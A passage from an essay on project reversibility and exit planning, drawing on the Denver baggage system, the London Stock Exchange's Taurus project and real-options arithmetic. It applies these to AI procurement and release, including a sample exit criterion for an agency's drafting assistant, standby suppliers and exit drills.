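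The city therefore got out of its commitment partly by passing it to United. United had shut down part of its system by March 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Officials Close Part of Denver Airport’s New Baggage System*, but kept the rest until 2005. By then it was in bankruptcy protection and looking for savings everywhere. AP's *United Airlines Will Abandon Troubled Automated Baggage System in Denver* reports that it expected to save about $1m a month by moving bags manually. Computerwoche's *United axes troubled baggage system at Denver airport* adds that United still had to pay the airport $60m a year under its lease. United was right to leave those payments out of its decision, because it owed them whether or not it used the system.

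Keil and Montealegre found the same phases at the London Stock Exchange, whose Taurus project was meant to replace paper in share trading. Peter Rawlins doubted Taurus when he became chief executive in 1989, but colleagues told him to leave it alone, and for three years he did. Bringing in a new decision-maker does little good if he has other priorities. When Rawlins acted, he refused the project more staff and commissioned two outside reviews. He chose Coopers & Lybrand, the firm overseeing the project, for one of them so that the board could not dismiss the findings as a rival's opinion. He also made sure the old system could carry on, and offered to take the blame. The exchange cancelled Taurus in March 1993, after spending more than £80m, and he resigned the same day.

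Both projects ended in an exit, so we cannot tell from them whether the four phases cause one. Managers who never exited may also have recognised the problem and looked for alternatives. Newspapers also reported every delay in both projects. They would not cover an AI assistant that saves half as much time as expected, so its owners would have to arrange the scrutiny themselves.

### What the right to leave is worth

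Suppose an agency can spend £10m on an AI system that will turn out to be worth either £18m or £4m, with equal chances. The average is £11m, so committing now is worth £1m. Alternatively, the agency can first run a £1m pilot that reveals which value is correct. If the news is good, it spends the £10m and gains £8m. If the news is bad, it walks away. The pilot is then worth

½ × £8m + ½ × £0 − £1m = £3m

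Now suppose that walking away costs L, because the pilot has already connected the system to other software and replaced some staff. The value falls to

½ × £8m − ½ × L − £1m = £3m − L/2

If leaving costs £4m (L = £4m), the pilot is worth £1m, no more than committing immediately. The agency should still leave after bad news, because carrying on would lose £6m. Once leaving costs more than £6m, carrying on loses less, so the agency is locked in by its own pilot and can no longer act on what it learned.

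| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Commit now | £1m |
| Pilot, with free exit | £3m |
| Pilot, when leaving costs £4m | £1m |
| Pilot, when leaving costs more than £6m | £0 |
| Pilot with free exit, when managers ignore bad news two times in three | £1m |
| Pilot with free exit, when delay cuts the gain from a good system by £4m | £1m |

The table also shows how much the psychological problem costs. If managers can leave for free but ignore two out of three bad results, the agency loses as much value as it would from a £4m exit cost. An agency therefore needs both a cheap exit and people who will use it. An exit plan can be worth buying even if the agency never uses it. If spending £0.5m beforehand cuts the cost of leaving from £4m to £1m, the pilot's average value rises from £1m to £2m after subtracting the cost of the plan.

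Economists first developed this reasoning for environmental decisions. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. They showed that the chance of learning more gives a planner a reason to hold back, even one who doesn't dislike risk. Claude Henry reached a similar result independently in the same year. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck extended the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm can be right to turn down a project with a positive expected return, because investing today gives up the chance to decide later. Committing now would likewise earn the agency £1m on average but give up that chance.

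A pilot also loses its advantage if waiting for its results means forgoing £4m that a good system would have saved. If exit is free, a pilot that gives the right answer with probability q is worth £(7q − 4)m, so it has to be right at least five times in seven to match committing now. A pilot in the council's first district might not be that accurate if the district's tenants and buildings differ from those in the rest of the city.

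If an option has no end date, managers can keep it open indefinitely instead of admitting failure. Zardkoohi (2004), in *Do real options lead to escalation of commitment?*, argues that this happens mainly outside unregulated, profit-seeking firms. If so, public agencies need a fixed decision date more than most companies do. Zardkoohi also notes that making the best use of an option requires flexible timing. A fixed date gives up some of that flexibility but is meant to ensure that someone makes a decision.

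### Which releases a developer can take back

The developer of a model faces the same problem when choosing how to release it. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) orders release methods by how much access they give outsiders. Methods that give more access are generally harder for the developer to reverse.

| Method | What the developer can still do | What it cannot easily undo |
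|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Switch the model off | Staff habits, and any theft of the model |
| Trial with a few outsiders | End access on an agreed date | What the testers have learned |
| Public app | Restore an older version or withdraw the model | Users' routines and attachments |
| API | Withdraw the model after giving notice | Other companies' products built on it |
| Copy on a customer's own computers | Stop updates and enforce the contract | The copy, if the customer will not delete it |
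| Published weights | Improve or withhold later models | Every copy already downloaded |

Some steps toward wider release are harder to reverse than others. Moving from a small trial to a public app adds users, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that withdrawing the model then gets harder over time. Once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot recall them. A developer that is unsure whether a model is dangerous can release it in an app first and publish the weights later, but it cannot publish the weights first and then restrict the model to an app.

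For a customer, the ranking can be the opposite. An agency that runs published weights on its own computers can keep the model even if the developer closes, raises its prices or objects to how the agency uses the model. It can also move the model to a hosting company.

A developer that still controls access to a model has milder options than withdrawing it. In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) proposed that developers prepare to correct a model after release because some dangers appear only in use. Their framework covers preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery, in that order. Corrections include restricting certain users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing a feature, prohibiting a use and shutting the model down. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a later report from the same institute, adds that developers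 need to log use continuously and set thresholds for acting. It also warns that new integrations can create risks that tests before release could not have found.

Small corrections matter because a developer may hesitate to shut down a popular product on uncertain evidence, but it can disable one feature the same afternoon. O'Brien and colleagues list potential harm to the company and coordination problems among the obstacles to such corrections. A company that is alone in restricting its model may lose customers to a rival. The corrections are untested proposals, and none works on a copy of the model that someone else already controls.

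### A sample exit criterion

Suppose a licensing agency has 200 caseworkers who answer applicants' letters. From 1 March 2027, 20 of them will use an AI assistant that drafts replies. Before the launch, the agency adopts the exit criterion in the middle column. The last column gives the easiest way to evade each part of the criterion.

| Part | What the agency writes | How someone could evade it |
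|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The assistant will cut the average time per letter from 10 minutes to 6. No more than 2 percent of replies will contain a serious error, the same as now. | Promise only "greater efficiency", or revise the forecast after seeing early results |
| Measure | From June to August, the auditor will select 400 assisted replies at random and have other staff check them. The time recorded will include corrections. | Give the assistant the easy letters, or leave out the time spent on corrections |
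| Threshold | The assistant fails if letters take more than 8 minutes on average, or if more than 16 of the 400 replies contain a serious error. | Check fewer replies, or treat 17 errors as close enough |
| Date | The decision is due by 15 September 2027. | Restart the clock whenever the supplier updates the model |
| Decider | The head of another division, who had no part in the purchase, may renew for a year if the assistant passes. | Choose an ally, or show her only the original business case |
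| Default | If the assistant fails or she does not sign a renewal, access ends on 30 September. | Grant one "temporary" extension after another |
| Fallback | Caseworkers return to standard templates. Until then, everyone in the trial answers one letter in five without the assistant. | Move the staff elsewhere and let the templates go out of date |

The time threshold is deliberately lower than the forecast. If a minute of staff time costs 50p and the assistant costs £1 a letter, it has to save two minutes a letter to be worth keeping. A saving of three minutes would fall short of the forecast but still leave the agency better off. If the threshold were six minutes, the agency would abandon a useful tool because the forecast had been too optimistic.

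The sample size matters as much as the threshold. Suppose the assistant makes serious errors in 6 percent of replies, three times the forecast rate. With a limit of 4 percent, it would pass about one time in twenty if 400 replies were checked, but about two times in five if 50 were checked. A manager who wanted to keep the assistant could therefore improve its chance of passing by cutting the budget for checking, without changing the threshold.

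Updates are a particular problem for AI because suppliers often replace a model within months. A manager can always blame bad results on the old version, and sometimes he will be right. The agency could let the supplier submit one new version by the end of May, before the measurements begin, and test any later version separately without moving the deadline. If the later version is as good as the manager says, the agency can start a new trial with its own forecast.

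Extensions need a limit as well. *De-Escalating IT Projects* describes a British council whose supplier demanded another £150,000 to redesign its purchasing software. The council paid, and development continued until the problems returned and work stopped. The licensing agency could allow one 60-day extension, only at the division head's request and with a published reason. The same article recommends appointing outside reviewers before a project gets into trouble. If the agency waits until September to find a reviewer, the assistant's supporters will have a say in the choice.

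The division head should have a funded alternative to renewing the assistant, such as a plan to improve the templates, because renewal would otherwise be the only option that feels like taking action. She should also sign a record of her decision either way. Letting the assistant lapse will look less like neglect if it is a recorded decision with a budget.

A chief executive could still cancel the criterion. The agency can make this harder by giving its auditor a dated copy and putting the expiry date in the supplier's contract. The chief executive would then have to negotiate a new contract and explain the change to the auditor. Evasion would still be possible, but either step would make it visible to someone who did not buy the assistant.

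### Standby suppliers and exit drills

An expiry date is useful only if the organisation can manage without the system when the date arrives, as ministers found when they had no replacement for Palantir ready for March 2027. *The Baggage System at Denver* draws the same lesson from the airport and advises installing backup systems from the start. GAO's figures allow a rough check on that advice. By February 1995 the delay would have cost about $275m, excluding spending on the backup and on changes to the automated system. A $51m backup that prevented all of that cost would have been worth buying at the start if the risk of such a failure exceeded about 19 percent. The true threshold should be somewhat higher, because construction problems also contributed to the late opening.

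The same arithmetic applies to a second AI supplier. Suppose keeping one approved and connected costs £200,000 a year and would save £3m in a forced exit. That is worth the money if the chance of a forced exit in any year is above roughly 7 percent. A second supplier is easier to justify for a system that screens every payment at a bank than for an assistant that drafts routine letters, where templates are probably enough of a backup.

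An untested standby supplier may fail when the agency needs it. Its product may depend on the same underlying model or data centre as the current one, so that one fault stops both. Prompts that work well with one model may work badly with another. The agency can find such problems while they are easy to fix by running an exit drill. It could send a week's letters to the second supplier, have caseworkers use the drafts, and record which connections broke, how long the change took and how many more errors appeared. In another drill, staff could work for a day without AI.

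Drills should involve more staff as the deployment grows. A drill with twenty caseworkers is weak evidence of what would happen with 200, since the other 180 might by then have forgotten how to use the templates. The agency could require a successful drill at the current size before each expansion. This would slow growth at the point where the council's local mistake became citywide.

### What reversibility costs

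Some of these costs appear in a budget. The agency has to pay a second supplier even in a year when nobody uses it, and may lose a discount by buying less from each supplier. If the assistant works as forecast, each letter that caseworkers answer without it takes four minutes longer, and because they answer one letter in five this way, the time saved falls by a fifth. Over many years that may exceed the cost of one disorderly exit.

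Staff may also resent having to maintain a skill they rarely use, or lose it anyway. Answering a few simple letters a week will not prepare a caseworker for difficult ones, so a smaller number of hard letters would be better practice than a fixed quota of easy ones.

Planning for reversal also weakens commitment. Keil and Montealegre acknowledge that projects usually need enthusiasm and even passion to get started. Caseworkers who expect the assistant to vanish in September have little reason to learn it well, and the supplier has little reason to adapt it to the agency's work. The trial might then fail because everyone treated it as temporary. A guaranteed minimum period would help, as would a promise that nobody's career will suffer if the trial ends. The six-month period in the sample criterion gives users three months to learn before measurement begins.

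Easy exits can also lead people to stop too early. Nearly a quarter of the escalated projects in the auditors' survey eventually succeeded. *When commitment to failing projects is perfectly rational* (Zulkey, 2023) uses Denver to introduce the case for sometimes continuing a failing project. A new system often performs worst in its first weeks, while its users are still learning, so a rule triggered by poor early results would end it just before it improved.

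Frequent checks make this worse. Suppose a good assistant has a 5 percent chance of failing any one monthly check through bad luck, and the agency stops at the first failure. Over a year, the chance of wrongly stopping is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46 percent

If the agency stops only after two failures in a row, the risk falls below 3 percent, but a bad assistant will stay in use for at least a month longer. That delay may be acceptable if the assistant merely saves less time than expected. If it wrongly tells applicants they have lost their licences, the agency should suspend it after the first serious case and investigate, even if the suspension later proves unnecessary.
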